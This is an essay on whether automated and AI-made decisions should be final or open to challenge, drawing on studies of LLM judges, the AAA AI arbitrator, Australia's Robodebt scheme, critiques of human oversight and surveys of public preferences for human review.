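The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a more ordinary dispute. Posner and Saran repeated an experiment with 61 federal judges about a passenger badly hurt in a friend's car. The passenger's damages for pain and suffering came to $750,000. Kansas law would cap them at $250,000, while Nebraska law would not, and the judge had to choose which state's law applied. A judge in Wyoming had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota's courts apply the law of the state most closely connected to the dispute, which was assumed to be the one where both people lived. The experiment had eight versions, which varied the court, the location of the accident and which party deserved more sympathy.

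The judges had 50 minutes to choose between two states, and 52% chose the legally correct one, which is about what chance would produce. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro were correct every time. The only models that did worse than the judges were older ones without reasoning training, and they did only slightly worse.

This is impressive evidence that current models can apply a stated rule to settled facts, but weaker evidence for making their decisions final. The experiment counted a decision as correct if it matched what the designers thought the law required, and South Dakota's standard leaves room for judges to disagree. The judges also received findings of fact, whereas people who challenge a decision often dispute the facts. And the experiment did not test whether reviewing the model's decisions would have improved them.

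Posner doesn't want AI to replace judges either. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which he noted that law students also apply rules rigidly and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. He shared Tasioulas's worry that an AI's stated reasons may not be its real ones. In close cases, he wants a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it".

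It is also unclear how consistent language models are. Posner and Saran describe research by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), who asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 to pick the winners of hypothetical disputes. The models often gave different answers to the same question, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, and some did so on up to half of the questions. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) also concludes that models' interpretations of legal language are unstable and don't match human judgments well. Newer models may be steadier. But if small changes in wording can still change the result, someone with a good adviser can choose favorable wording and regain, at the first decision, the advantage that finality was meant to remove.

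*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, a 2026 study of criminal sentencing, compared models' sentences with the average of a group of judges, since nobody knows the correct sentence. Every model came closer to that average than the judges themselves did. But averaging removes much of the judges' noise while keeping any bias they share. A system that always gave the average sentence would score perfectly even if the judges as a group were much too harsh. The study is therefore good evidence that the models are consistent, but it can't establish that they are accurate.

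Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object that automation changes the decision itself by giving too much weight to what people can quantify. This objection applies less to models that read letters and legal arguments. They also observe that humans often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output, so a human check can't be relied on to fix a bad automated decision.

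### Ending the dispute

People and organisations need disputes to end. A landlord can't safely let a flat to someone else while the previous tenant might win it back, and a university has to know which places are free. For this reason, courts set short deadlines for appeals, usually defer to the trial judge on the facts, and refuse to reopen most final judgments even if someone later finds a mistake. Robert Jackson, a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote in 1953 that the court was infallible only because it was final. Huq cites another American judge, Henry Friendly, who argued that at some point the limited resources used by an extra safeguard substantially outweigh its benefit.

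Courts that limit appeals usually still allow one. The need to settle matters supports a short deadline and perhaps a single, final review, but it doesn't support having no review at all.

Delay also does harm. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2020 that of the roughly nine million people who appealed against a refusal of disability benefits between 2008 and 2019, about 110,000 died before they got a final decision. Those people needed faster reviews, because abolishing appeals would have shortened the wait only by leaving the refusals in place.

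The argument from speed is stronger when delay harms other people, such as the next family on a housing list or users whom a scam account is still contacting. Even then, a decision can often take effect while the review continues. A platform can suspend the account today and restore it next week, though an eviction is much harder to undo.

### The AI arbitrator

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's ruling. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers such cases, launched what it calls an AI arbitrator. The launch statement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), limits it to two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. The AAA trained the system on rulings from its own construction cases and refined it with human experts,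 according to *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes a process that both parties must opt into; otherwise the case goes to ordinary arbitration. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal sources. The AI system summarises these, and the parties check and correct the summaries. The system then identifies the key issues and analyses them for a human arbitrator, who can edit the issues and comment on the analysis. It then drafts an award, which the human arbitrator revises as needed and issues. The parties never see the system's analysis of the issues or its draft award. The association reports that early cases ended 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less.

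The AI writes a draft, but only the human arbitrator has the authority to make the final decision. *International Arbitration*, a note by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the resulting award as final and binding. US courts can set such awards aside only on narrow grounds, such as fraud or an arbitrator's bias, and an ordinary mistake isn't enough.

It is harder to establish how much the human really decides. An arbitrator who receives the issues, the analysis and a finished draft from one system may find it difficult to think of a different answer. The AAA's page gives time and cost savings but not how often arbitrators change the proposed result, which would be more informative. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports an apparently novel decision in Canada that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI. The article also raises the question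 of how anyone could detect such reliance without an obvious sign, such as an invented citation.

Arbitration between construction companies is a limited precedent for decisions about tenants or benefit claimants. Both companies choose the procedure, and either can refuse it. A tenant who signs a standard lease that makes the AI's rating final has formally agreed to it, but with less freedom to refuse.

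The example also separates two claims that people tend to combine when they argue for finality. The need for settlement and speed is a reason to make the process final at some point. Accuracy and consistency may be reasons to keep a human from changing the AI's answer, but they don't rule out review by another AI. The property company could give its tenant two weeks to send evidence to a second system, then treat that system's decision as final. Catherine Taylor could have corrected her record under that arrangement, which would exclude only a final decision by a human and would keep most of the benefits claimed for finality.

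### Which decisions could be final

Making the first automated decision final requires a good average score, a right answer that someone can measure, training data that records that answer, and errors that do not fall mainly on one group. Huq accepts much of this, and excludes decisions that lack enough past data or a measurable target. Huq also excludes decisions that are not purely factual, and considers those with an ethical element unsuitable for a machine.

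Lending only partly meets the first condition, because the lender learns whether applicants would repay only if it accepts them. Wrong refusals therefore don't show up in its data. The same is true of tenant screening and, in part, of bail decisions. A system can look accurate on the people it accepted while it turns away good applicants, and the people it turned away are among the few who could report the problem.

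Michigan's MiDAS system shows the harm that final decisions can do when the data don't establish the right answer. According to the Psyche essay, MiDAS flagged 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent by algorithm between 2013 and 2015, and about 85% of those accusations were false. The accusations carried large financial penalties. When human officials worked with MiDAS, about 44% of their fraud findings were still false. Huq reasonably asks whether any affordable way of detecting fraud would have worked. If none would, the state should not have made either kind of accusation final.

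A system can also make errors more often for one group than another, even when its score means the same thing for everyone. Suppose there are two groups of 100 would-be tenants, and 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second wouldn't pay their rent. In each group, the system refuses 80% of the non-payers, and 80% of the people it refuses are non-payers. It refuses 50 people in the first group, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, 4 of them wrongly. It therefore refuses 20% of the good payers in the first group (10 of 50) but only 5% in the second (4 of 80). Huq notes that no system can equalise all the usual measures of error in such cases, and that human decision-makers face the same problem, often with more errors overall. This is a fair defence of using the system instead of a human, but it doesn't justify denying a good payer in the first group the chance to prove that they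 would pay.

| Decision | Measurable right answer? | Do the data record it? | Who may bear more of the errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a suspicious card payment | Yes | Usually, once the cardholder replies | People who spend in unusual ways |
| A benefit with a fixed income limit | Yes | Only if the income records are right | People with irregular pay |
| A loan or a lease | Yes, in principle | Not for people refused | Good payers in groups with more non-payers |
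| An accusation of benefit fraud | Partly, because it depends on intent | Only if somebody investigated properly | People with incomplete records |
| An exam grade without an exam | No | No | Strong students at weaker schools |
| A prison sentence | No agreed answer | Only what judges did before | Groups that judges treated harshly |

The card payment comes closest to meeting all three conditions, and a mistaken block is usually easy to undo. But the bank learns whether a block was right largely by asking the customer, and it lifts the block when the customer confirms the payment. So even this system depends on the affected person being able to dispute the decision.

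## The case for checking the whole system instead of single decisions

The arguments so far concern what should happen after a system has decided someone's case. Other critics think this is too late. They consider appeals and human sign-off weak safeguards, and think governments and companies should focus on deciding whether to use a system at all, testing it before launch and auditing its results afterwards.

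In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, a critique of the GDPR's supposed right to an explanation, Edwards and Veale (2017) argue that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use such rights well. Automated systems are often used to make decisions about welfare claimants, who tend to have the least of all three. Edwards and Veale warn that a right people can't use in practice can give them an illusion of control, much as clicking "I agree" on a privacy notice does. They put more hope in the parts of the GDPR that don't depend on complaints, such as certification by outside bodies and the impact assessments that deployers must carry out before risky uses of data.

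Even a rich and well-advised person can't detect some faults from a single case. In the earlier example, a system wrongly refused 20% of the good payers in one group of tenants and 5% in another. A refused tenant from the first group knows only about their own refusal, which would look the same if the rates were equal. Someone who compared ten good payers from each group would expect 2 wrong refusals in the first and 0.5 in the second, a gap that chance could easily produce. With 400 from each group, the expected numbers are 80 and 20, a gap that chance can't plausibly explain. Only someone with access to many files, such as the deployer or a regulator, can make that comparison. Even they have to find out which of the refused tenants would have paid, perhaps by having the company accept a random sample of them, which landlords are unlikely to volunteer to do.

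### Green's objection to human oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other papers that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does, and twelve of those let people request human intervention afterwards. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. The other seven require or recommend "meaningful" human involvement, which they don't define precisely, though they suggest that the official should be able to disagree with the system, understand it and weigh all relevant information.

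These policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, but Green reads the research as showing that people mostly can't, whether they defer to the system or override it. Green also faults the right to human intervention for relying on people to ask for help after a decision has already harmed them.

The other flaw is that a human check can make a bad system look acceptable. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about the tool's errors but let judges consider its scores in sentencing because they could use their discretion. It then upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because if the score can't change any sentence, there is no reason to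 use it, and if it can, the worries about its accuracy still stand.

Green's alternative is "institutional oversight", in which an agency has to justify a system before using it. The agency would write a report showing that the system has passed rigorous and open tests, that an algorithm is suited to the decision, and that the use isn't one governments should ban outright, as Green thinks they should with police facial recognition. If officials are to oversee the system, the agency would have to show by experiment that they can do it well, and keep tracking their overrides after launch. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the report. One model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

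Green would divide the work between humans and algorithms as follows.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only humans, with an algorithm where research shows that it helps | Only humans |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only humans, with an algorithm where research shows that it helps |

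The evidence Green cites is stronger against sign-off than against appeals. Much of it concerns people who saw a prediction and had to judge whether to follow it, whereas someone who appeals can bring a payslip or a doctor's letter that the system never had. Green also wants evidence that adding an algorithm improves human decisions, but makes human-only decisions the default in the mixed cases without asking for evidence that those are any good. The table assumes that algorithms apply fixed rules, which is less true of language models.

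### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of these arguments. It ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, but made hundreds of thousands of decisions with little or no human involvement.

Claimants with part-time or casual work had to report their income every fortnight because their benefit depended on it. The tax office held only the totals that employers reported for longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme spread each total evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what the claimant had reported.

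Suppose a student earned A$1,200 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then stopped working and claimed a benefit for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. The year's total is A$15,600, which averages A$600 over 26 fortnights. The system would treat the student as if they had failed to report A$600 a fortnight while on benefits. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the student would appear to owe A$250 for each of those 13 fortnights, or A$3,250 in total, when they owed nothing.

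In the speech *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, the Australian judge Kyrou (2024) explains that the department then asked the person to account for the discrepancy. If the person didn't reply, or the department rejected their explanation, it raised a debt and added a 10% "recovery fee". It could then take the money from their benefits or tax refund, or send debt collectors. Before Robodebt, officers had checked the most suspicious mismatches by hand and often contacted the employer.

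Carney (2026), in *Australian Social Services Scandals*, reports that the number of debts rose from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week at the peak. The department's own data showed that fewer than one in ten claimants had steady fortnightly incomes, so an average was a poor guide for nearly all of them.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia approved the settlement of a class action and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Carney gives a higher count of 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. One mother told the court that her son had died by suicide after the government demanded money she said he didn't owe.

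People could challenge a debt, and most of those who reached a tribunal won on the question of averaging. In the first of two tiers at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions, 431 rulings between 2016 and 2022 questioned the use of averages and about 114 accepted it, according to Kyrou. Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that averages couldn't prove a debt and that the method was unlawful. The department didn't address the lawfulness of averaging in its written submissions in that case, and it then decided it had no grounds to appeal.

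These rulings each settled one debt and left the method in place. The tribunal didn't publish first-tier decisions, and the department treated them as the opinions of individual members. The department never appealed to the second tier, which usually published its decisions. An internal recommendation in May 2018 was against appealing because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

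The department didn't mention the rulings in later cases either. Nobody told its secretary about them, although the secretary had a legal duty to take such rulings into account. The official who ran internal reviews later admitted never reading a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Only about one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal.

Secrecy only partly explains why the scheme lasted. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry, noted that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. In April 2018, Carney wrote in *Robo-Debt Illegality*, published by AUSPUBLAW, that the tribunal had invalidated many debts and that the government had never defended its legal position there. The scheme continued for another year and a half.

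A case in open court finally ended it. Deanna Amato, represented by Victoria Legal Aid, sued in the Federal Court after the government took her tax refund to pay a debt based on averaging. The government returned the money but wouldn't agree to pay interest, so the case continued (Carney, University of Sydney, 2023). In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averages alone, and it then conceded in court that Amato's debt was unlawful.

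The Australian government later promised to refund the A$751 million and paid another A$112 million to settle the class action in 2021. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for about 125,000 people. That brought the total cost to more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

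The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) found that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. It recommended a clear route to review for anyone subject to an automated decision, access to the algorithms for independent experts, and a body with the power to audit automated decisions. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish its significant rulings, and that departments be legally required to help the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government. During Robodebt, officials had withheld records from the Ombudsman. The Australian Government accepted the recommendations, at least in principle, but it still hadn't set up the audit body when Carney wrote in 2026.

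Robodebt shows that hundreds of successful challenges can leave a faulty method unchanged. But checks on the whole system failed too. In December 2014, before the scheme began, the department's own lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law. A review before launch should catch that kind of fault, and this one did, but the government went ahead anyway. Green's requirement of public approval might have made that harder if it had forced the agency to publish the advice. One claimant's case finally stopped the scheme, in a court whose rulings the government couldn't ignore or keep quiet. So Robodebt is better evidence for giving checks some force than for preferring audits to appeals.

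### What audits miss and appeals reveal

Audits can miss faults that appeals would find. Suppose a system mishandles a combination of circumstances that occurs in one case out of 5,000. A random sample of 1,000 cases has about an 82% chance of including none of these cases, since (1 − 1/5,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.82. If the system decides a million cases, about 200 people get a wrong answer, and any of them could report it. An auditor who works from the files will also approve decisions, such as the refusal of the tenant with the new job, that are wrong because the file leaves something out.

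Landau and Dempsey similarly argue that a challenge to one decision can uncover errors that affect many. Appeals give auditors cases in which somebody has checked the facts and worked out the right answer. Auditors could use these cases to decide where to look, then draw a random sample to estimate how common an error is, which appeals alone can't show. After the first few rulings against averaging, for example, the department could have taken a hundred old debts, obtained the payslips and counted how many of the debts were real.

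Audits matter most where people can't appeal. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system, suspends payments to jobseekers who appear to have missed a requirement. Carney reports that in one quarter it covered 641,135 people and suspended payments to about 30% of them. A tribunal can't review these suspensions because they don't count as final decisions. People usually get the money back later, but even a short suspension can leave someone unable to buy food. In 2025 the Ombudsman found that officials were running the system unlawfully, partly because nobody had updated the software after a change in the law made some penalties discretionary. Deloitte, which the government hired to check the system, couldn't give an assurance that any part of it was lawful.

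Kaminski (2019), in *Binary Governance*, argues for combining system-wide oversight with individual rights. Audits, impact assessments and codes of conduct, which companies often develop with regulators, are better than individual rights at reducing error and bias across a system. Individual rights protect people's dignity and make deployers justify what they did. Kaminski thinks these rights also put outside pressure on companies, which might otherwise exploit their cooperation with regulators. In Kaminski's view, the GDPR contains both approaches but opens too little of the system-wide oversight to the public.

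For this to work, somebody has to collect what appeals reveal. Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced an older tribunal in 2024, must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions or policy implications. Its leaders must also look for systemic problems in its cases and report them to ministers, and its annual report must summarise this work. Kyrou would like to think that these rules would have led the old tribunal to act on Robodebt by March 2017. Carney is less optimistic, because a tribunal can notice a pattern only if enough people bring cases.

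A public register could do the same for each deployer. The EU's Digital Services Act already makes online platforms report how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. A fuller register would add the grounds of successful challenges and any rule or model the deployer changed as a result. Listing the changes would be most useful, because the Australian department could have published its tribunal losses every year and still kept using income averaging.

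For *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), a design study on AI in city government, researchers interviewed civil servants after showing them a video of an imagined system that residents could petition the city to change. From the interviews, they derived five feedback loops through which disputes could change a system's policy and software as well as individual decisions. They recommend using all five, although the interviews also showed that this takes time and money.

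### Challenges by groups

Unions, advocacy bodies and law firms can supply the money and expertise that most individuals lack, and they can compare many cases. The Robodebt class action won compensation for about 394,000 people. The judge thought it unlikely that anyone could have brought the case if the law firm, Gordon Legal, hadn't agreed to be paid only if it won. Economic Justice Australia, an advocacy group for welfare claimants, found that the jobseeker system was counting a 28-day deadline from the wrong date. It estimated that this error put about 310,000 people at risk of losing their payments.

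Groups can also challenge a method in court without proving that any individual decision was wrong. In the Netherlands, civil-society organisations and FNV, a trade union federation, sued over SyRI, a system that combined government data to flag possible welfare fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life. In Houston, a teachers' union sued over a secret formula that scored teachers on their pupils' test results. A federal judge let the case go ahead in 2017 because teachers couldn't check their scores, and the school district then agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

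The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit body to complain for them, and member states may allow such bodies to act without anyone's authorisation. The Royal Commission asked the Australian government to consider the public value of legal aid and community legal centres when it next reviewed their funding.

Collective cases can disadvantage some of the people they cover. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the Robodebt class action got no money from the 2021 settlement and lost the right to bring similar claims. The judge considered their claims weak because officials had worked out their debts from real payslips and bank statements. The judge let only the 680 who had objected leave the case.

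### The US workshop's recommendations

The 2024 workshop on government AI that Landau and Dempsey helped to run aimed to make systems open to challenge from the start. One participant, who has severe physical disabilities, described how difficult it was to challenge decisions by Idaho's Medicaid agency after it automated its assessments of need. The workshop led to 17 recommendations, which include the following:

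- Agencies should notify the public before they decide to adopt an automated system, and consult people while they develop it.
- The people whom a system will affect should help to design and test it.
- Contracts should require contestability as a core feature and stop suppliers from using trade secrecy to block challenges.
- Agencies should test the process for challenges on realistic cases before launch.
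- Notices should tell people, in terms they can understand and act on, that an automated process played a part in the decision.
- The same standards should apply to states that run federal programmes and to private systems that the government relies on, such as credit scores.

The workshop's organisers also wanted a central institute to train officials, so that agencies could learn from each other's mistakes. They wrote for agencies carrying out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the advice doesn't depend on it. Robodebt would have failed several of these tests. At one stage, phone numbers and email addresses were deliberately left off its debt notices, according to research that Carney cites.

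Landau and Dempsey add that some AI techniques may be incompatible with contestability, and that agencies shouldn't use them to make decisions about individuals. Under this rule, an agency would be able to deploy a system only if people could challenge its decisions and it met Green's requirements for accuracy and transparency.

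## What affected people, professionals and organisations prefer

Each of the three positions includes a claim about what people want. These preferences matter to the argument from procedural justice and show which safeguards people would miss, but they can't show which arrangement leads to fewer mistakes.

### What job seekers choose

Researchers can use a *choice-based conjoint experiment* to estimate how much a feature, such as a right to appeal, matters to people. Participants choose repeatedly between two options whose features the researchers vary at random, and the researchers compare how often people pick options with and without that feature. Asking people directly whether they want a right to appeal isn't very informative, because few people turn down a benefit when they don't have to give anything up for it.

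Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, gave 1,919 US job seekers eight choices, each between two hiring systems. The systems varied in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and which of four safeguards they offered: an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, a human re-review after a rejection, and an independent bias audit.

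| Change to the hiring system | Increase in how often people chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
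| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

On average, human involvement mattered to applicants about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. This average may partly reflect a minority with strong feelings.

Job seekers valued an appeal about equally at every error rate. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat a change of up to 5 percentage points as negligible, and the changes for the appeal, the opt-out and the audit all fell within that limit. Yet an appeal ought to be worth more when a system makes more mistakes. If a re-review corrected half of all wrongful rejections, it would rescue 15 in every 100 qualified applicants when the system wrongly rejected 30% of them, but 5 when it wrongly rejected 10%.

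They take this as evidence against the view that people want procedures only to correct errors. It fits the view that people value a fair process partly for its own sake, but it could also be that people comparing six features at a time don't combine them. Job seekers clearly noticed the error rates, which had a large effect on their choices, but they may have considered errors and the appeal separately. They may also have doubted that an appeal would work in a system that made so many mistakes. The descriptions gave no information about the quality or speed of the re-review.

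Job seekers valued having an AI screen applicants before a human sees them almost as much as having the AI only make suggestions. The gap was 3 percentage points, and it didn't grow as wrongful rejections became more common. This is odd, because a human who sees only the applicants the AI passes can't help anyone it wrongly rejects. Some people may have been responding to the word "human" more than to anything the human would do for them.

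The audit's low score is a weak argument against checking whole systems, because individuals rarely see the benefits of an audit and the audit in this experiment covered only bias. But an employer that replaced re-review with an audit would take away something applicants care about more.

Employers also can't assume that people who apply approve of AI hiring. On a five-point scale, job seekers rated its legitimacy at 2.85 on average, but their intention to apply to employers that use it averaged 3.24. About 8% doubted its legitimacy but intended to apply anyway, presumably because they needed a job.

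### Why people want a human reviewer

*What's the Appeal?* (2022), by Henrietta Lyons and colleagues, used the conjoint method, asking people to choose between review processes that differed in who conducted the review, the way the review was conducted and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. In a separate survey, people rated human review with a chance to take part as the fairest.

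According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the results, rejected borrowers gave more weight to the type of review and its speed than to whether the reviewer was a human or an AI. Some people might therefore choose a prompt AI review over a slow human one if only the AI review let them put their case.

In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, the same group (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) proposed that people prefer human review because they want control over the process, which improves their chance of a good result, and expect a human to be easier to influence than an algorithm. In their online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives preferred human review more strongly. Participants valued interaction with the reviewer because it let them influence the reviewer and make sure the reviewer understood them.

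A tenant with a new job needs a reviewer who understands what the job means for the rent. But someone who was correctly refused, like Huq's imaginary Elizabeth Taylor, also benefits from a reviewer who is easy to influence. A preference for human review is therefore not good evidence that human reviewers are more accurate, and may partly reflect an expectation that they can be influenced.

Some people do not expect to persuade a reviewer. For *Contestability on the Margins*, researchers asked people from marginalised groups in the United States and India about applying for public services, from the application to the appeal. Their answers cast doubt on the assumption that human review is enough to make an algorithmic process accountable. Some were afraid to contest a decision. People whom officials have mistreated for years, for instance because of race or caste, have less reason to expect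 another official to help.

In another conjoint study, published in 2025, Lyons, Miller and Velloso varied five features of a review and asked people to choose between versions from the perspectives of eight stakeholders. People preferred a human reviewer, a fresh decision, direct contact with the reviewer and a low cost. The perspective they took made little difference.

This suggests that people with nothing at stake broadly agree on what a good review looks like, but it is weak evidence that real stakeholders agree. Someone who imagines being a bank manager doesn't have to pay the reviewers, meet a target for bad loans or explain a backlog to a regulator. They may also not know what bank managers worry about, and so answer with what they would want as a customer. To find out whether banks want the same review as borrowers, researchers would have to ask people who run banks, and preferably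 see what kind of review they pay for.

### A human who decides and a human who watches

People don't seem to consider a process much fairer just because a human supervises it. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people a fictional case in which a bank rejected Kim's loan application a few hours after she applied. The versions differed in whether the bank explained the decision, whether a person oversaw the system, and whether Kim could contest the result. For half the participants the loan was for a holiday, and for the rest it was for a home.

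The right to contest made people rate the procedure as fairer, and it accounted for about 14% of the variation in their ratings after allowing for the other features. Explanations made people rate the bank as having informed Kim more fairly, and this effect was larger. Human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair people thought the procedure was, and the data were about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect than if it had one. The size of the stakes didn't change these results.

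People didn't think Kim had a say in the process, even when Kim had a right to contest the decision. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice in the process at −1.84 without that right and at −0.81 or −0.65 with it, depending on what Kim could contest. The right worked mainly by making people see the decision as correctable, which is close to what a right to contest means.

In their written comments, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, whether or not the version they had read already included some. Only 13 thought a human should always make the final decision. Forty-seven praised the speed, because Kim could quickly look for a loan elsewhere. Yurrita and colleagues also found hints that human oversight slightly lowered people's ratings of the process for consistency and freedom from bias.

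*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, did find that human involvement made a difference. It was based on a system that the city of Amsterdam had suggested for detecting illegal holiday rentals. The researchers first interviewed 21 people who rent out their properties to tourists, then showed 223 other people a description of such a system. In some descriptions the AI decided alone, while in others it flagged suspicious rentals and a human evaluated each case and made the decision.

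People thought that the human and AI together were more able and more benevolent than the AI alone, and probably more honest too. The average benevolence rating rose from −1.68 to −0.49 on the same scale from −3 to 3, so people still didn't believe the city meant well. Those who rated the decision-maker as more able and more honest also tended to rate the process as fairer, but benevolence made no clear difference. It mattered much less whether the system used fixed rules or probabilities, or whether its data were public.

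Yurrita and colleagues suggest that the two studies had different results because the humans had different jobs. In the loan study, a person supervised the system and stepped in when its confidence was low. In the rental study, a person made every decision. This explanation is plausible and fits the job seekers' preference for a human who decides. But the decisions and the questions in the two studies also differed. A borrower can go to another bank, but people can't choose which city government enforces the rules on their flat.

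Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, tested more degrees of involvement. They asked 1,598 Americans to rate the fairness of procedures for deploying police, admitting students to a school and deciding where to settle refugees. Each person read about one of four arrangements in all three settings.

| Arrangement | Average fairness, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
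| A human always analyses the case, with help from an algorithm | 5.20 |
| A human decides without an algorithm | 4.89 |
| A human has the final say but usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 |
| The algorithm decides and no human can override it | 4.64 |

People preferred a human with an algorithm to a human without one, partly because they expected more accurate results. They liked an algorithm deciding alone least, even though they expected it to be about as accurate as a human alone. The differences were small, and every arrangement scored above the midpoint of the scale. Preferences did not appear to depend on whether people imagined the procedure applying to themselves or to the public.

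The third row is the worrying one because people rated a human who usually goes along with the algorithm about as fair as a human who decides every case unaided. If the public judges fairness this way, an agency can get most of the credit for human judgment by formally putting a person in charge who seldom uses their own judgment. This is close to Green's complaint that human oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. It is also a reason not to use fairness ratings to decide how much human involvement the law should require.

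### When people prefer the algorithm

Many people will choose an algorithm over a human if it offers them some advantage. For *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch (2022) surveyed over 4,000 people in the United States. Each person imagined one of four decisions: whether they would win a coffee-shop gift card, get a bank loan, join a clinical trial of a promising treatment, or have to pay a traffic fine. The researchers randomly assigned a human or an algorithm to make the decision, then described how the two compared on factors such as cost, speed and accuracy, and let the person switch.

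Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, by Bambauer and Risch, reports that 65% of people chose a human over an algorithm when they knew nothing about accuracy and everything else was equal. Practical advantages changed many people's choices. When the algorithm cost less or offered a larger benefit, 61% chose it, compared with 43% when it offered the same terms as the human. When one decision-maker had a high error rate and the other a low one, 74% chose the more accurate. When the algorithm was faster, 57% chose it, compared with 48% when it was as fast as the human.

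The stakes also mattered somewhat. 56% wanted a human for the traffic fine, while 56% wanted the algorithm for the gift card and 58% for the bank loan. People also tended to stay with whichever one the researchers had assigned them, so a company that uses an algorithm by default and offers a human on request will probably get few requests.

Overall, people chose the algorithm 52% of the time, which the researchers say challenges the usual belief that people dislike algorithms. That figure doesn't mean much by itself, because it depends on how often the survey gave the algorithm an advantage. When both decision-makers had the same known error rate and nothing else differed, 60% to 64% picked the human. So people mildly preferred humans, but a better price could outweigh that preference.

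The survey also asked people to choose a decision-maker before they knew the result. A borrower could sensibly choose the cheap algorithm to consider a loan application and still want a person to hear an appeal after a refusal.

How fair people think an algorithm is also depends on what they compare it with. Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, asked a nationally representative sample of US parents how a school should choose which pupils get scarce tutoring. The options were an algorithm that predicts which pupils are at risk, a school counsellor's judgment, requests from parents, fixed rules and a lottery. Parents rated the algorithm as fairer than the alternatives, especially the lottery. Most earlier studies had compared algorithms only with human judgment, although schools and housing authorities often use rules, queues and lotteries instead.

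Richer and more liberal parents preferred the algorithm's impersonal approach, while poorer and more conservative parents put more trust in what counsellors and parents know about a child. Research on schools might suggest the opposite, because it finds that staff respond more readily to well-off parents who push for what they want. Poorer parents may know this and still think that a formula will miss something important about their child.

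Johnson and Zhang then told parents about one way the algorithm was biased against disadvantaged pupils. Most of those who had rated the algorithm as fairer now opposed its use, and opposition was strongest among parents with low incomes or less education, whose children would suffer most from the bias. Relying on average preferences is therefore risky, because a school could find majority support for a system among parents who have little to lose from its mistakes.

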